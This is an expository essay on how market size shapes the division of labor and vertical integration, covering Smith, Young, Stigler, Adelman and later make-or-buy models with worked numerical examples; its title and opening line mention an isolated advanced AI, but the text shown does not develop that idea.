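# Market size and vertical integration: why young industries make their own inputs, and what this implies for an isolated advanced AI

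## Smith and Young on the division of labor and the size of the market

The division of labor is the splitting of work into separate tasks done by different people or firms. Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the size of the market limits the division of labor, because nobody can live by one narrow trade without enough customers for its product. Economists have since applied this idea to how industries are organized, and in particular to why firms in small, young industries make materials and tools that firms in large industries buy. The same reasoning bears on whether an advanced AI system cut off from all other producers would make everything it needed for itself.

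Coffee has to be bought as green beans, roasted, brewed and sold. Each of these distinct operations is a stage. In *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, the American economist George Stigler (1951) proposed viewing every firm as a series of such stages, which he called "functions", from buying and storing materials to selling the output and giving buyers credit. A café that roasts its own beans is vertically integrated, meaning that one firm carries out several successive stages. If the café stops roasting and buys from a roastery that serves forty cafés, it is using a specialist supplier, a firm that performs one stage and sells it to many buyers. Economists call this change vertical disintegration.

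The roastery's advantage comes from increasing returns, meaning that average cost falls as output rises. Suppose a roasting machine costs $200 a week regardless of output, and beans cost $10 a kilo. A café that roasts 10 kilos a week pays $30 a kilo, $20 of it for the machine. A roastery that roasts 400 kilos a week pays $10.50 a kilo. Whether anyone can run such a roastery depends on how many cafés are close enough to buy from it. The total demand a producer can reach is called the extent of the market, and it depends on population, income and the cost of transport and trade.

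### Smith's pins, nails and Highland farmers

In *Of the Division of Labor*, the first chapter of his book, Smith describes a pin workshop he had seen in which ten men divided about eighteen operations among themselves. One drew the wire, another straightened it, others cut and pointed it, and making the head took two or three operations. The men were poor and their machinery was mediocre, yet together they could make more than 48,000 pins a day, or about 4,800 each. Smith estimated that an untrained man working alone could not have made twenty pins a day, and perhaps not even one.

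That comparison sets a trained team against an untrained individual, so some of the difference comes from training rather than the division of labor. Smith's figures for nails are more modest but probably more informative, since one person makes the whole nail, blowing the bellows, heating the iron and forging every part. A smith who had never made nails would manage two or three hundred bad ones in a day. A smith who made them now and then could make 800 to 1,000. Boys under twenty who had never done any other work made more than 2,300 each. Specializing in nails thus more than doubled output, even compared with a smith who already knew how to make them.

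Smith traced the gain to three sources. The first is dexterity, as with the boys. The second is the time saved by not switching between kinds of work; a country weaver who also farms has to walk between loom and field, and takes a while to settle to each. The third is machinery. Smith thought that workers who attend all day to one simple operation are likely to find shortcuts in it. He told of a boy tending the valve of an early steam engine who tied a string to it so that it would open and shut by itself while he played. He added that many other improvements came from the makers of machines, once machine-making had become a trade of its own.

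The chapter ends with a laborer's woollen coat, which takes a shepherd, a wool-sorter, a comber, a dyer, a spinner, a weaver and many more, as well as the miners, furnace-builders and smiths who produced the shepherd's shears. These people worked for a great many businesses, whereas the pin-makers all worked for one. Smith treated both cases as the division of labor, and the only reason he gave for the difference was that a trade supplying the whole population employs too many people in each branch to fit in one building. His account explains how finely people divide their work, but it explains very little about who employs them.

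Smith argued in his second chapter that the division of labor arose from exchange, not from anyone's wise design. He concluded in the third chapter, *That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, that people can specialize only as far as they can exchange the surplus of their own work for what others make. In the Scottish Highlands, where families lived eight or ten miles from the nearest smith, carpenter or mason, every farmer had to be butcher, baker and brewer for his own household. A country carpenter did every kind of work in wood, from cabinets to cart wheels. Nobody in the remote Highlands could work as a nailer, because the market was too small. A nailer who made a thousand nails a day would make 300,000 in a year of 300 working days, and Smith judged that he could not sell even one day's output there in a year.

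The Highland household baked and brewed for itself because it had nobody to buy from, not because it was good at either. It had nobody to buy from since the scattered families around it could not have kept a baker busy.

Cheaper transport enlarges a market even if the population doesn't grow. Smith compared a wagon with a ship on the route between London and Edinburgh. Two men and eight horses took about six weeks to carry some four tons each way. A ship with six or eight men carried 200 tons in about the same time. Moving that much by land would have taken fifty wagons, a hundred men and 400 horses. William Playfair, who edited the book in 1805, objected that such a wagon could carry eight tons, but even on his figure the land route needs fifty men to do the work of eight at most. Smith concluded that industry subdivides first along coasts and navigable rivers and only much later inland.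 His historical survey is loose, and he admitted that he had no well-attested histories for the early manufactures of Bengal and eastern China. It is still useful for its account of Egypt, India and China, which did not encourage foreign commerce but, he said, grew rich from trade along their own rivers and canals. The market that matters is the demand a producer can reach, and a large country can supply that within its own borders.

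Smith also saw that the seasons limit the division of labor in farming, however large the market is. Ploughing, sowing and reaping happen at different times of year, so no one can do just one of them all year. He thought this might be why agriculture improved more slowly than manufacturing.

### Why one firm does not take over each industry

Smith's proposition has the awkward implication that firms can keep cutting costs by merging until only one is left. Suppose a producer has a fixed cost *F* and a cost *c* for each unit. An output of *Q* then costs *F* + *cQ* in total, or *F*/*Q* + *c* per unit, so the average cost falls as output grows. If two such firms produce *Q* between them, they spend 2*F* + *cQ*, and one can save *F* by absorbing the other.

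Stigler saw two possible conclusions, both unattractive. Either the extent of the market limits the division of labor and monopoly should be the normal condition of industry, or competition is the normal condition and Smith's proposition is false or unimportant. Many important industries were and are competitive, yet Smith's example of the Highland farmer is also convincing. David Ricardo, Nassau Senior and John Stuart Mill, the leading British economists of the next two generations, continued to affirm increasing returns in manufacturing and, according to Stigler, ignored the conditions under which competition could last.

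Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), wanted to reconcile increasing returns with competition. He separated internal economies, the savings a firm gets from its own resources, organization and management, from external economies, which depend on the general development of the industry. A small firm can enjoy external economies as fully as a large one, so they give no firm a reason to absorb its competitors. The best example is a manufacturing district, where Marshall noted that subsidiary firms, each doing one small branch of the work for a great many customers, could keep expensive specialized machines in constant use even though no single customer was large.

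Marshall also argued that firms decline before they can take over their trade, because founders age and their successors have less energy. He compared firms to the trees of a forest, which tower over their neighbors for a time and then lose vigor. He conceded that the great joint-stock companies had weakened this rule, since they often stagnate without dying.

Stigler reports an objection to external economies from the American economist Frank Knight, who pointed out that savings external to one industry may well be internal to another. The subsidiary firm with the expensive machine has increasing returns of its own, so we still need to explain why it does not monopolize its own small trade. Hart (2021), in *Marshall's External Economies*, argues that Stigler, like Piero Sraffa before him, misread Marshall, and that Marshall never meant external economies chiefly as a way to reconcile competition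 with increasing returns. Hart may be right about Marshall, but Knight's objection does not depend on what Marshall meant.

### Young on roundabout production

The American economist Allyn Young took up Smith's proposition in *Increasing Returns and Economic Progress* (1928), an address he gave to the British Association that September. He said that a single firm looks fairly stable, making much the same products each year on a growing scale, while outside it new products appear, firms take up new tasks and whole industries come into being. Adding up the internal economies of all the separate firms would not account for all of these changes, so he proposed studying industry as one connected whole.

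Young first corrected Smith on machinery. Smith had credited inventions to workers who came to know one task well. Young thought the main point was that dividing a complicated process turns it into a succession of simple ones, some of which a machine can do. The gain comes from what he called roundabout methods, in which people first make tools, machines and intermediate products, and then use these to make the thing they want.

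Such methods are profitable only when output is large enough. In Young's example, it would be wasteful to make a hammer to drive a single nail when any awkward object within reach will do, or to equip a factory with special jigs, lathes and conveyors to build a hundred cars. Henry Ford's methods would have been absurd at a small output, and Young supposed that they would have lost money even at outputs that other car makers called large. How much special equipment for making hammers is worth building also depends on how many nails people want to drive.

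Young gave a reason for separate firms to own this equipment. In most industries, he held, there are effective though elastic limits to the size at which a firm is economical, so a single firm usually produces only a small part of its industry's output. It can use roundabout methods only to a limited extent because it has too few units over which to spread their cost. But a method too expensive for any one firm may be very profitable when its benefits are spread over the industry's entire output. New firms then take up that method, sell to the whole industry, and become an industry themselves.

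Young's example was printing. Marshall had already remarked that the first printers had to make all their own appliances, while in his own day separate trades supplied even a printer in the American backwoods. Young wrote that the successors of the early printers include the makers of wood pulp, paper, inks and their ingredients, type-metal and type, the trades that prepare illustrations, and the manufacturers of tools and machines for all of these. Some of them also sell to industries unrelated to printing. Young saw two side benefits in this arrangement. Managers can specialize, although he warned against making much of that, and each stage can locate where it is cheapest, such as near its raw material or near a large town.

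### How one industry's growth enlarges the market for others

Smith's proposition is that the division of labor depends on the size of the market, so Young had to explain what makes a market large. A market is large if its buyers can absorb a large annual output, which area or population alone doesn't ensure. People's power to buy depends on what they produce, because they ultimately exchange goods for other goods. For the economy as a whole, then, the size of the market is the volume of production, provided the various kinds of production stay in some balance with each other. Substituting this into Smith's proposition gives, in Young's words, "the division of labour depends in large part upon the division of labour".

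He insisted that this was more than a tautology, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that weavers find a way to make 10 percent more cloth, and the price of cloth in terms of other goods falls by 5 percent. The weavers' output now buys about 4.5 percent more of everything else. Shoemakers meet a larger demand, which may justify a machine that did not pay before. Shoes get cheaper and the shoemakers have more to spend on cloth, so the improvement in weaving enlarges the market for both trades. This depends on demand being elastic, in the special sense that a larger supply of one good buys more of other goods. If the price of cloth had fallen by 15 percent, the weavers' larger output would have bought about 6.5 percent less than before, and the shoemakers would have lost business.

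Young concluded that economic expansion can continue with a stationary population and no new scientific discoveries, as long as demand is elastic and returns increase. Change "becomes progressive and propagates itself in a cumulative way". Sandilands (2000) takes the lesson to be that growth is itself a major source of growth, and notes that Young doubted the ordinary tools of supply and demand could explain why growth tends to sustain itself instead of running down.

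Young also described what slows the growth of markets and the division of labor. Demand for some products soon stops responding to lower prices, and some raw materials are scarce. Many improvements are expensive at the start and have to wait until the expected benefits are large enough. Above all, the process takes time. He thought even an industrial dictator with foresight and knowledge could not achieve half a century's ordinary progress in a few years, because workers have to learn new trades and often move house, and capital takes time to build up and costs more the faster anyone tries to accumulate it.

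A note at the end of the paper illustrates the second point with two goods. A community that would be better off with a different combination of them must first move some labor from direct production to indirect uses, such as making equipment, so the output of one good falls before the output of the other rises. The cost of the change depends on its speed. Young compared the community to a mountain climber, who has to suit his pace to his strength and the slope, though this doesn't mean he might as well have stayed at the bottom.

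Young's evidence for all this was slight. Apart from printing, his main case was the high productivity of American workers, which many in Britain attributed to better management. Young replied that their only evidence was the difference in results they were trying to explain. He thought the most important single factor, taking natural resources as given, was the size of the American domestic market, which had no internal tariffs. But he offered no measurements, and claimed only that in some industries, by no means all, methods were profitable in America that would not have been profitable elsewhere. Colacchio (2005), in *Reconstructing Allyn A. Young's Theory of Increasing Returns*, finds that formal definitions of increasing returns do little to explain what Young meant by the term, since he always tied it to economic progress in general. This breadth makes his theory suggestive but hard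 to test.

### What Young left unexplained

The largest gap concerns the limits to a firm's economical size. Young introduced these limits as something "we must" assume, and the step from roundabout methods to separate industries depends on them. Without them the monopoly problem returns, because a single giant printer could own the pulp mill, the ink works and the type foundry, run each at full scale and keep every saving for itself. Market size would still determine how many specialized operations existed, but not how many firms.

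Young wrote that under particular conditions firms obviously do take on more stages of production as output rises, but that he knew of no satisfactory statement of those conditions. He observed only that the opposite movement, towards more and narrower industries, was the characteristic one. Young therefore explained why ink-making should eventually become a separate industry, but not when a given printer should stop making ink, or why the same printer might go on binding its own books. Stigler, writing twenty-three years later, complained that Young had openly avoided the problem by declaring the firm, and perhaps the industry as well, too small a unit for the analysis. Stigler's own solution was to give each stage inside the firm its own cost curve.

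## Stigler's life cycle of integration and disintegration

### A cost curve for each stage

A cost curve plots a firm's cost per unit against the number of units it makes. Textbooks usually draw one curve for the whole firm, but Stigler drew one for each stage of production. In some stages the cost per unit keeps falling as output rises, as it does with the café's roasting machine. In others it keeps rising, and in still others it falls and then rises in a U shape. Stigler assumed that each stage's output stays in fixed proportion to the final product, as when a cement maker bags every 100 pounds it produces, and that each stage's cost depends only on its own output. The firm's average cost is then the sum of the average costs of its stages.

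This gave him an answer to Smith's dilemma about monopoly. A firm with some falling-cost stages stops growing before it owns the industry, because the rising costs of its other stages eventually outweigh the savings. The café that roasts and sells 10 kilos of coffee a week illustrates this if we add two more invented costs. Beans and roasting cost it $30 a kilo. Brewing equipment costs another $200 a week, or $20 a kilo at this output. Serving gets harder as the room fills up, so serving each kilo costs $4 times the number of kilos sold that week, which is $40 at 10 kilos. The total is $90 a kilo, and it would be slightly higher at either 9 or 11 kilos. The café therefore has no reason to grow, even though roasting alone would get cheaper at any larger output.

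On Stigler's account, the café may roast its own coffee because the industry is too small to keep a large-scale specialist roaster in business. Similarly, an industry may sell too little of a product to support a merchant who deals only in that product, produce too little of a by-product to support a firm that processes it, or have too few people who want market information to support a trade journal. The firm then does these things itself, at a high cost per unit, as Smith's Highland farmer did his own baking.

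### How growth lets a specialist take over

As more cafés open, the town's demand for roasting grows, although no single café roasts more than before. At some point there is enough work to support a roastery, and the cafés stop roasting and buy from it. At first it is the only roastery in town.

Stigler pointed out that even a monopolist cannot charge the firms that give up the stage more than they would spend doing it themselves. A café that can roast for $30 a kilo will not pay $35 for roasted beans. A roastery serving forty such cafés spends $10.50 a kilo, so its price must be between $10.50 and $30.

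A café that buys roasted beans no longer has to spread the cost of a roasting machine, so the output at which its average cost is lowest drops from 10 kilos a week to about 7. This makes the ceiling on the roastery's price slightly higher than Stigler stated, because a café that shrinks to that output could pay about $33 a kilo for roasted beans and have the same average cost as before. The ceiling also depends on cafés being able to go back to roasting. A café that has sold its machine would need time and money to do that, which gives the roastery some room to raise its price.

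According to Stigler, further growth brings more firms into the new industry until it becomes competitive, and it may then hand over parts of its own work to still narrower specialists. He gave very little argument for this step. If roasting gets cheaper at every larger output, one big roastery can always undercut two smaller ones, and Knight's objection to Marshall applies again. *Entry and Vertical Disintegration* (de Fontenay and Hogendorn, 2006) criticizes him for having no clear answer about monopoly among the specialists. He could have repeated his argument about the original firm, since a roastery has stages of its own, such as delivery, whose costs may rise with output. But he needed to assume that these costs do rise and that nothing stops new suppliers from entering. *Market size and vertical integration* (Elberfeld, 2002) confirms the prediction in a formal model, provided that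 entry is free and firms compete.

Specialization can also stall because firms depend on each other to move first. A café that closes its roasting room needs a roastery to buy from, but a roastery needs cafés that no longer roast their own beans. In de Fontenay and Hogendorn's model, an industry in which every firm is integrated can stay that way even when specializing would be more efficient, because no firm can profitably specialize on its own.

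When a stage has rising costs, however, the firm need not give it up altogether, because it can do a small amount cheaply itself. Stigler's example was a car maker that casts some of its engine parts and buys the rest. His theory therefore allows a firm to make and buy the same part at once.

### When stages affect each other's costs

The assumption that stages have independent costs is doubtful, and Stigler gave counterexamples. A steel plant that processes ingots while they are still hot saves heat, so it is cheaper to do the two stages together. Steelmaking also produces scrap, which the plant reuses to make steel. In other cases stages compete, most often for managers' attention, as when an owner has to neglect the factory to supervise sales. The more stages a firm takes on, the harder they are to coordinate.

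Stigler thought that stages usually compete in this way. If so, a firm that gives up a stage will tend to produce more of its final product. The café example went the other way, because independent costs made the best size smaller. His evidence came from a study of the Lancashire textile industry by S. J. Chapman and T. S. Ashton. In 1911, firms that both spun and wove had 47,634 spindles on average, while firms that only spun had 68,055, about 43 percent more. But the study found the opposite for weaving, where the combined firms had more looms than firms that only wove. Stigler reported both results and said the question needed much more work.

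The Lancashire figures are evidence about the size of firms rather than the life cycle. They compare two kinds of firm in one year, when the industry was already very large, so we can't tell from them whether spinning firms had stopped weaving because the market grew or had never woven at all.

### Young, grown and declining industries

Stigler predicted from this theory that growing industries typically disintegrate vertically, while declining ones integrate. Economists mostly remember the paper for this prediction.

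Stigler wrote that young industries "are often strangers to the established economic system". They need new kinds or qualities of material that nobody sells, so they make their own. They design their equipment and often build it. Potential customers do not know how to use the product, and the firms cannot wait for them to work out the technical problems, so the firms solve these themselves. They also have to persuade customers to give up existing products, because no merchants specialize in doing so. They have to find scarce skilled workers, and in earlier times they often brought them from abroad.

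Once the industry reaches a certain size and looks likely to last, many of these tasks are large enough to support other firms. These firms begin to supply the materials and equipment, market the product, find uses for the by-products, and even train the workers.

When the industry declines, its suppliers' market shrinks with it. Eventually some stages have too little work to support an independent firm, and the surviving producers have to bring those stages back in-house.

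Stigler's account of young industries combines two reasons for integration, small scale and novelty. The first follows directly from the cost curves. The second does not depend on scale, because a firm may need a very large quantity of some material and still have to make it if nobody outside the firm yet knows how. The two usually occur together, but growth solves only the problem of scale. Novelty stops being a reason to integrate once know-how spreads, which can happen quickly or slowly in a market of any size.

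Adelman (1955), in *Concept and Statistical Measurement of Vertical Integration*, disagreed with this account of young industries. He thought that a new industry begins by fitting into the existing economy and rearranging resources that are already available. The first railroads were feeders for canals and turnpikes, the car was a rich man's toy, and wireless was intended for telegraphy between ship and shore. As the industry grows, its firms want more than suppliers can deliver, and in different proportions. Suppliers do eventually reach a larger and cheaper scale, as Stigler said, but only after a delay. In the meantime, the growing firms often set up their own sources of supply or sales outlets, and they tend to keep them.

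Adelman concluded that the argument applies to the difference between a large industry and a small one, but not between an expanding industry and a contracting one, which is a serious correction to the life cycle. The cost curves compare two positions after suppliers have had time to adjust, but don't show how long the adjustment takes. An industry that doubles in two years could integrate for a while and still end up with the same division of labor as one that doubles in thirty.

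### What the evidence amounts to

Many economists of the time believed that firms take over more stages of production as they grow. The usual example was United States Steel, which mined its own ore, ran its own railroads and ships, and made barrels, oil-field equipment and even houses. Stigler thought economists had based too many of their views on half a dozen giant corporations, so he looked for broader figures, though he admitted that none were "wholly conclusive".

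Stigler's best data were two counts of American companies with more than one manufacturing plant. Willard Thorp did the count for 1919, in the Census Bureau's *The Integration of Industrial Operation* (1924), and Walter Crowder did the one for 1937. A company counted as having successive stages if one of its plants made the raw material for another.

| | 1919 | 1937 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies on the list | 4,635 | 5,625 |
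| Companies with successive stages | 602 | 565 |
| Share of all companies listed | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| Share of companies with plants in two or more industries | 34.4% | 27.5% |

The decline is real but small, and is weak evidence for the theory. The 1937 list was more complete, so some of the fall in the shares may come from adding companies that had never been integrated, although the number of companies with successive stages also fell slightly. Stigler conceded that companies with several plants had probably become more important, and that integrated firms might therefore have made a larger share of all manufactures in 1937 than in 1919. Adelman added that the 1937 study counted a company once whether it had two plants or two hundred. It also missed integration inside a single plant, which was how most large rubber firms worked. Above all, the counts combine growing and declining industries,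 for which the theory makes opposite predictions.

Adelman preferred to measure integration by value added, which is roughly the value of a plant's output minus what it paid for materials. The more stages of production a plant does itself, the larger value added is as a share of its output's value. For American manufacturing as a whole, he found a share of 40.0 percent in 1849 and 43.5 percent in 1939, with no clear trend in between, while the value of the products rose from $1.0 billion to $56.8 billion. If growth always led to disintegration, this share should have fallen. But the average covers industries of every age, and new ones kept appearing, so it does not refute a theory about the life of each industry.

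Stigler had used the same ratio in a footnote to compare industries. In 1939 the seventeen industries with the highest value added relative to sales averaged 16,540 wage-earners, and the seventeen with the lowest averaged 44,449, which fits his view that small industries are more integrated. But the ratio also depends on the kind of work. In a comment on Adelman, Irston Barnes of the Federal Trade Commission pointed out that a watch company will have a higher ratio than a simple metal-working firm even if each carries out only one stage, because watchmaking uses so much skilled labor.

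Stigler's historical example was the cotton textile machinery industry. At first, each cotton mill built a machine shop to make and repair its own machines. The machinery makers later became a separate industry, which at various times stopped building locomotives and machine tools, designing mills, and selling directly to customers. When the market for cotton textiles declined in the 1920s, the machinery firms added new products, including paper machinery, oil burners, and refrigerators.

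The early part of this history fits the theory, since a stage once performed inside the mills became a separate trade. The later part fits much less well. Dropping locomotives narrows a firm's range of products and adding refrigerators widens it, but neither changes the number of stages the firm performs on textile machines. Under the theory, firms in a declining industry take back stages they used to buy, but Stigler gave no example of this. He acknowledged that the life cycle was "not a wholly rigorous implication" of Smith's proposition, because firms in a growing industry may specialize by making fewer products as well as by performing fewer stages.

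His most vivid case is gunmaking in Birmingham, still the world's leading center for small arms in 1860. About 5,800 people in the borough worked in the trade in 1861, most of them in a small district around St Mary's Church. The master gun-maker seldom had a factory. He bought barrels, locks, sights, triggers and ramrods from independent makers, kept them in a warehouse, and sent them out to a long series of craftsmen who each did one operation. One fitted the barrel and lock into the stock, another prepared the barrel for rifling, and others hardened, polished, engraved and adjusted the parts.

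Stigler directed this example at people who assume that dealings between firms are expensive and dealings within a firm are free. It shows that a large trade packed into a few streets could run on an enormous number of small purchases. It is weaker evidence about growth, since it describes one place at one date. Stigler noted in a footnote that American innovations later revolutionized gun production, and he thought Birmingham's organization had been poor at technical experiment. Specialist firms can make a known product cheaply and still be bad at changing how it is made.

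### Why a growing industry may integrate anyway

Stigler thought vertical integration had causes other than market size. The most important, in his view, was a price that fails to balance supply and demand because of monopoly or regulation. American firms carried out many vertical mergers during and just after the Second World War to get around price controls and allocations.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the legal maximum price of steel sheet is $50 a ton. A steel mill stops expanding output when one more ton would cost $50 to make, even if a manufacturer would pay $80 for it. Both would gain from trading at $65, but that would be illegal. If the two firms merge, they no longer need a price for the steel that passes between them, so they can increase output until the cost of an extra ton equals its value. According to Stigler, this was why radio makers started making cabinets and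 steel firms started making fabricated products.

Cartels have a similar effect. In 1893 the coal producers of the Rhineland and Westphalia formed a syndicate and raised their prices. German steel companies, which had mostly bought their fuel, began to acquire mines, as did Krupp, the shipping line Norddeutscher Lloyd, and the cities of Cologne and Frankfurt. Stigler added that a cartel makes such purchases easier because each member may sell only its quota. Its future profits therefore need not be large even at high prices, and a customer may find it worthwhile to buy the whole business. The coal case shows the ceiling on a specialist's price, because customers who could mine coal for less than the syndicate charged began to do so.

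A monopolist may also integrate to charge different customers different prices. The Aluminum Company of America wanted to sell aluminum cable for less than its ingot price because cable had to compete with copper. It also wanted to keep prices higher where competition was weaker. It could do both only by making the cable itself. Finally, Stigler thought integration might keep out new competitors, who would need the money and knowledge to enter several stages at once.

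These exceptions make the theory harder to test. Someone who finds a fast-growing industry taking over its suppliers has to rule out a supplier cartel and government price controls before counting the case against the theory. But cartels and price controls leave records, so the exceptions can't be used to explain away every unfavorable case. Adelman's slow suppliers are a harder problem for the theory, because growth alone can produce them, without monopoly or regulation.

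### Small economies and transplanted workmen

Transport costs do much to limit the size of a market, so firms can enlarge the market for their suppliers by settling near each other. Stigler suggested that industries can spread out only once they are large, and have to draw together again when they shrink. As evidence he noted that American shoe factories in industrial areas had 137 employees on average in 1937, against 314 elsewhere. One would expect this difference if factories with suppliers nearby do less for themselves, although the figures cover only the number of workers, not what they did.

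Stigler applied the same reasoning to whole countries. He thought nineteenth-century England benefited from the size of its economy as well as from its early start, which people often cited. Its economy was the largest in the world, so it could support more specialists than any other, particularly in railroads, shipping and banking, which serve every industry.

When Stigler wrote, many poorer countries were importing American machines and methods. He warned that America would often be a bad model for them, because its methods relied on a vast network of supporting industries that a small economy does not have. A small economy's schools and colleges could not give people such narrow training, and it would lack the specialists who improve materials and products. At best it could copy what American firms did this year, but not their "methods of changing things next year", so he expected such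 economies to be very rigid. He offered no figures for this, and he said little about trade, which lets a small country use other countries' specialists.

For support, Stigler cited Franklin's 1760 pamphlet *The interest of Great Britain considered, with regard to her colonies*, which some bibliographers have credited to Richard Jackson. Franklin was discussing why France and Spain had failed, even with government help, to draw away Britain's hardware and woollen industries. He argued that each workman in an advanced manufacture is expert only in his own part, so a man who goes abroad alone "is lost without his fellows". Persuading a complete set of workmen to leave together is extremely difficult. Even if a king pays to bring them over, they find many things missing, and death, discontent and desertion easily break up the group, until everyone gives up and the project "vanishes into smoke".

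Stigler left out the more general lines just before this. As printed in *Essays of Benjamin Franklin* (1927), they describe a manufacture as part of a system that includes suppliers of materials, makers of machines, channels for selling the goods, and the credit and confidence on which all of them rely. "A part of such a system cannot support itself without the whole", and the part perishes before anyone can assemble the rest. Yet cotton mills that had no machinery industry to buy from survived by building machine shops and making the missing part of the system themselves.

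## Models of when growth makes firms buy instead of make

Stigler's cost curves explain why a specialist needs many users, but it takes a short calculation to show how many it needs and whether their size matters.

### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers. A stage costs *F* dollars a year to run at all, and *c* dollars for each unit. One firm needs *q* units a year, and all the other users need *R* units between them. If the firm does the stage itself, each unit costs *F*/*q* + *c*. A specialist who supplies everybody has a cost of *F*/(*q* + *R*) + *c* per unit. Suppose the specialist charges exactly that, and that buying adds a transaction cost of *t* per unit, which covers finding, bargaining with, monitoring and relying on an outside supplier. Buying is then cheaper when

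*F*/*q* − *F*/(*q* + *R*) > *t*

The left side of this make-or-buy condition is what the firm saves by sharing the fixed cost with other users, and *c* drops out because it is the same for everyone. The fixed cost exists because some inputs, such as a furnace, are indivisible. Edwards and Starr, in *A Note on Indivisibilities, Specialization, and Economies of Scale*, argue that the gains from specialized labor are a special case of economies of scale from indivisibility. For example, learning a skill takes a worker just as long whether he will use it once or every day.

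Let *F* be $1,000 and *t* be $2. The table shows what happens when all the firms in an industry are the same size.

| Firms | Units per firm | Fixed cost per unit in-house | Fixed cost per unit at the specialist | Saving from sharing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | $2.50 | $0.625 | $1.875 | Make |
| 10 | 400 | $2.50 | $0.25 | $2.25 | Buy |
| 5 | 800 | $1.25 | $0.25 | $1.00 | Make |
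| 100 | 800 | $1.25 | $0.0125 | $1.2375 | Make |

Four firms that each need 400 units perform the stage themselves, because sharing a supplier would save less than the $2 it costs to deal with an outsider. When the industry grows to ten such firms, they buy from a supplier instead. If six of them later close, the remaining four take the stage back, as in Stigler's life cycle.

Firms that need 800 units each never buy, however many of them there are. Their own fixed cost is only $1.25 a unit, so buying can't save them more than that. In general, a firm that needs *F*/*t* units or more, here 500, gains nothing by buying from such a specialist. Ten firms that need 400 units each buy, while five that need 800 make their own, even though total demand is 4,000 units in both cases.

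Growth therefore favors specialists when it comes from more users, and integration when it comes from larger ones. Decline has the opposite effects. Ten firms of 800 units each do the stage themselves, but if demand halves and all ten survive at 400 units, they start to buy. A declining industry would then become less vertically integrated, contrary to Stigler's prediction. Stigler had a reason to expect growth to come from new firms, since the rising costs of a firm's other stages keep it from getting much larger. But many industries have grown mainly through the growth of a few companies, and for these the condition does not generally support his life cycle.

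Dufeu (2004), in *Market Size and Vertical Equilibrium in the Context of Successive Cournot Oligopolies*, reached a similar result with a different model. In it, a few firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and each is better at one stage of production than at the other. A firm that specializes does only what it does best, but this leads to a double markup, because the input maker and the final seller each add their own. Suppose customers will buy 20 − *P* units at a price of *P* dollars, and a unit costs $4 to make. An integrated monopolist would charge $12, sell 8 units and earn $64. If one monopolist makes the input and another sells the final product, the first charges $12 for the input and the second raises the price to $16. They sell only 4 units and earn $48 between them. In Dufeu's simulations, more firms choose to integrate as consumers become more numerous or value the product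 more, unless the number of firms grows in proportion.

The rule about firm size has an exception when buying itself requires a large fixed cost. Suppose a firm must spend $600 a year on engineers who adapt its product to standard parts, and each part then saves it $1 after all other costs. The firm would do this if it used 800 parts a year, but not if it used 400. Limão and Xu, in *Size, Trade, Technology, and the Division of Labor*, model fixed costs of this kind, which firms pay to adopt technologies that rely more on intermediate goods. Larger markets make the expense worthwhile, and because firms are also each other's customers, their purchases enlarge the market further, as Young had argued. Whether larger firms make or buy therefore depends on whether the main fixed cost comes from performing the stage themselves or from adapting to bought inputs.

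### What the specialist charges

The example assumed one specialist who charges only average cost. A lone specialist might charge much more, up to the ceiling Stigler described. Competition would bring the price down, but each competitor has to pay *F*. If two specialists share the ten firms of 400 units, each makes 2,000 units at a fixed cost of $0.50 apiece. The buyers' saving falls from $2.25 to $2 per unit, and the transaction cost takes all of that $2.

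For this reason the result depends on how suppliers enter and compete. In Elberfeld's 2002 model, which confirmed Stigler's prediction under free entry and competition, firms choose whether to integrate, and their choices determine the industry's structure. The usual mechanism in models of this kind is that the number of suppliers grows more slowly than the market. Each additional supplier reduces the markup, so every supplier has to sell more units to recover its fixed cost. As the market grows, suppliers become larger and more numerous, and the price of the input falls.

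Elberfeld finds that integration instead increases with market size if entry into the input market is restricted or the suppliers collude. The worked example shows one way this can happen. Suppose colluding suppliers charge $0.40 more than *c*. With the transaction cost, a buyer pays $2.40 above *c*, which is still less than the $2.50 that a firm of 400 units would spend in-house. If the industry then grows from ten firms of 400 units to twenty firms of 450, the in-house cost falls to $2.22 above *c*. A specialist who charged average cost would add only $0.11 to the $2 transaction cost, so the firms would keep buying. But if the colluding suppliers keep their price, buying still costs $2.40 above *c*, and all twenty firms will make the input themselves.

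If all customers were identical, suppliers would presumably cut their price before they lost them all. But if customers differ in size, suppliers may prefer to keep the price high and let the largest customers leave, as the German steel companies left the coal syndicate by buying mines.

Elberfeld (2001), in *Explaining Intraindustry Differences in the Extent of Vertical Integration*, assumes that buying an input saves a firm some fixed costs and that competition among input suppliers is imperfect. He finds that some firms may make the input while others buy it, even if they all start out identical. A likely reason is that each additional buyer raises the price of the input, until the next firm does better by making its own. Finding both kinds of firm in an industry therefore doesn't prove that they differ in skill or technology.

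The arrival of specialists need not make the final product cheaper either. According to Elberfeld's *The Emergence of Intermediate Markets and Social Welfare* (2003), consumers gain nothing as long as integrated and specialized firms exist side by side. This makes sense if the integrated firms are only just breaking even, because the price of the final product still has to cover their costs, which have not changed. If anyone can enter the final market, the suppliers keep the whole gain as profit. If anyone can enter the supply trade too, new firms compete away that profit but also divide the output among too many plants, which destroys the economies of scale, as in the small example of the two specialists sharing ten customers.

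### Buyers and suppliers who wait for each other

In the worked example, buying from a specialist saves a firm money only if enough other firms buy too. If only one of the ten firms bought, the specialist would make 400 units at the same cost as the firm itself, and the buyer would be $2 a unit worse off. With five customers, buying costs the same as making, so at least six firms have to switch together before any of them gains.

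de Fontenay and Hogendorn model this problem. Each of their firms has a fixed stock of some critical resource, such as specialized equipment, and needs two inputs for its final product. Making either input has increasing returns, while turning them into the final product has decreasing returns. Firms can trade inputs, but part of what they buy is lost on the way. If a firm buys ten units and only nine are usable, the missing unit represents the transaction cost.

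In another invented example, 5 units of the resource make 25 units of an input and 10 units make 100. An integrated firm with 10 units of the resource divides them equally between two inputs and gets 25 units of each. If two such firms each specialize in a different input and swap half of their output, each keeps 50 units of its own input and receives 50 of the other, of which 45 are usable, so both have far more of each input than if they were integrated. But a firm that specialized alone would have 100 units of one input and no firm set up to sell it the other.

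The increasing returns also mean that no firm in this model both makes and buys the same input. Once a firm can trade, it does best to put its whole resource into one activity. Stigler's car maker could both make and buy castings because its casting costs rose with output.

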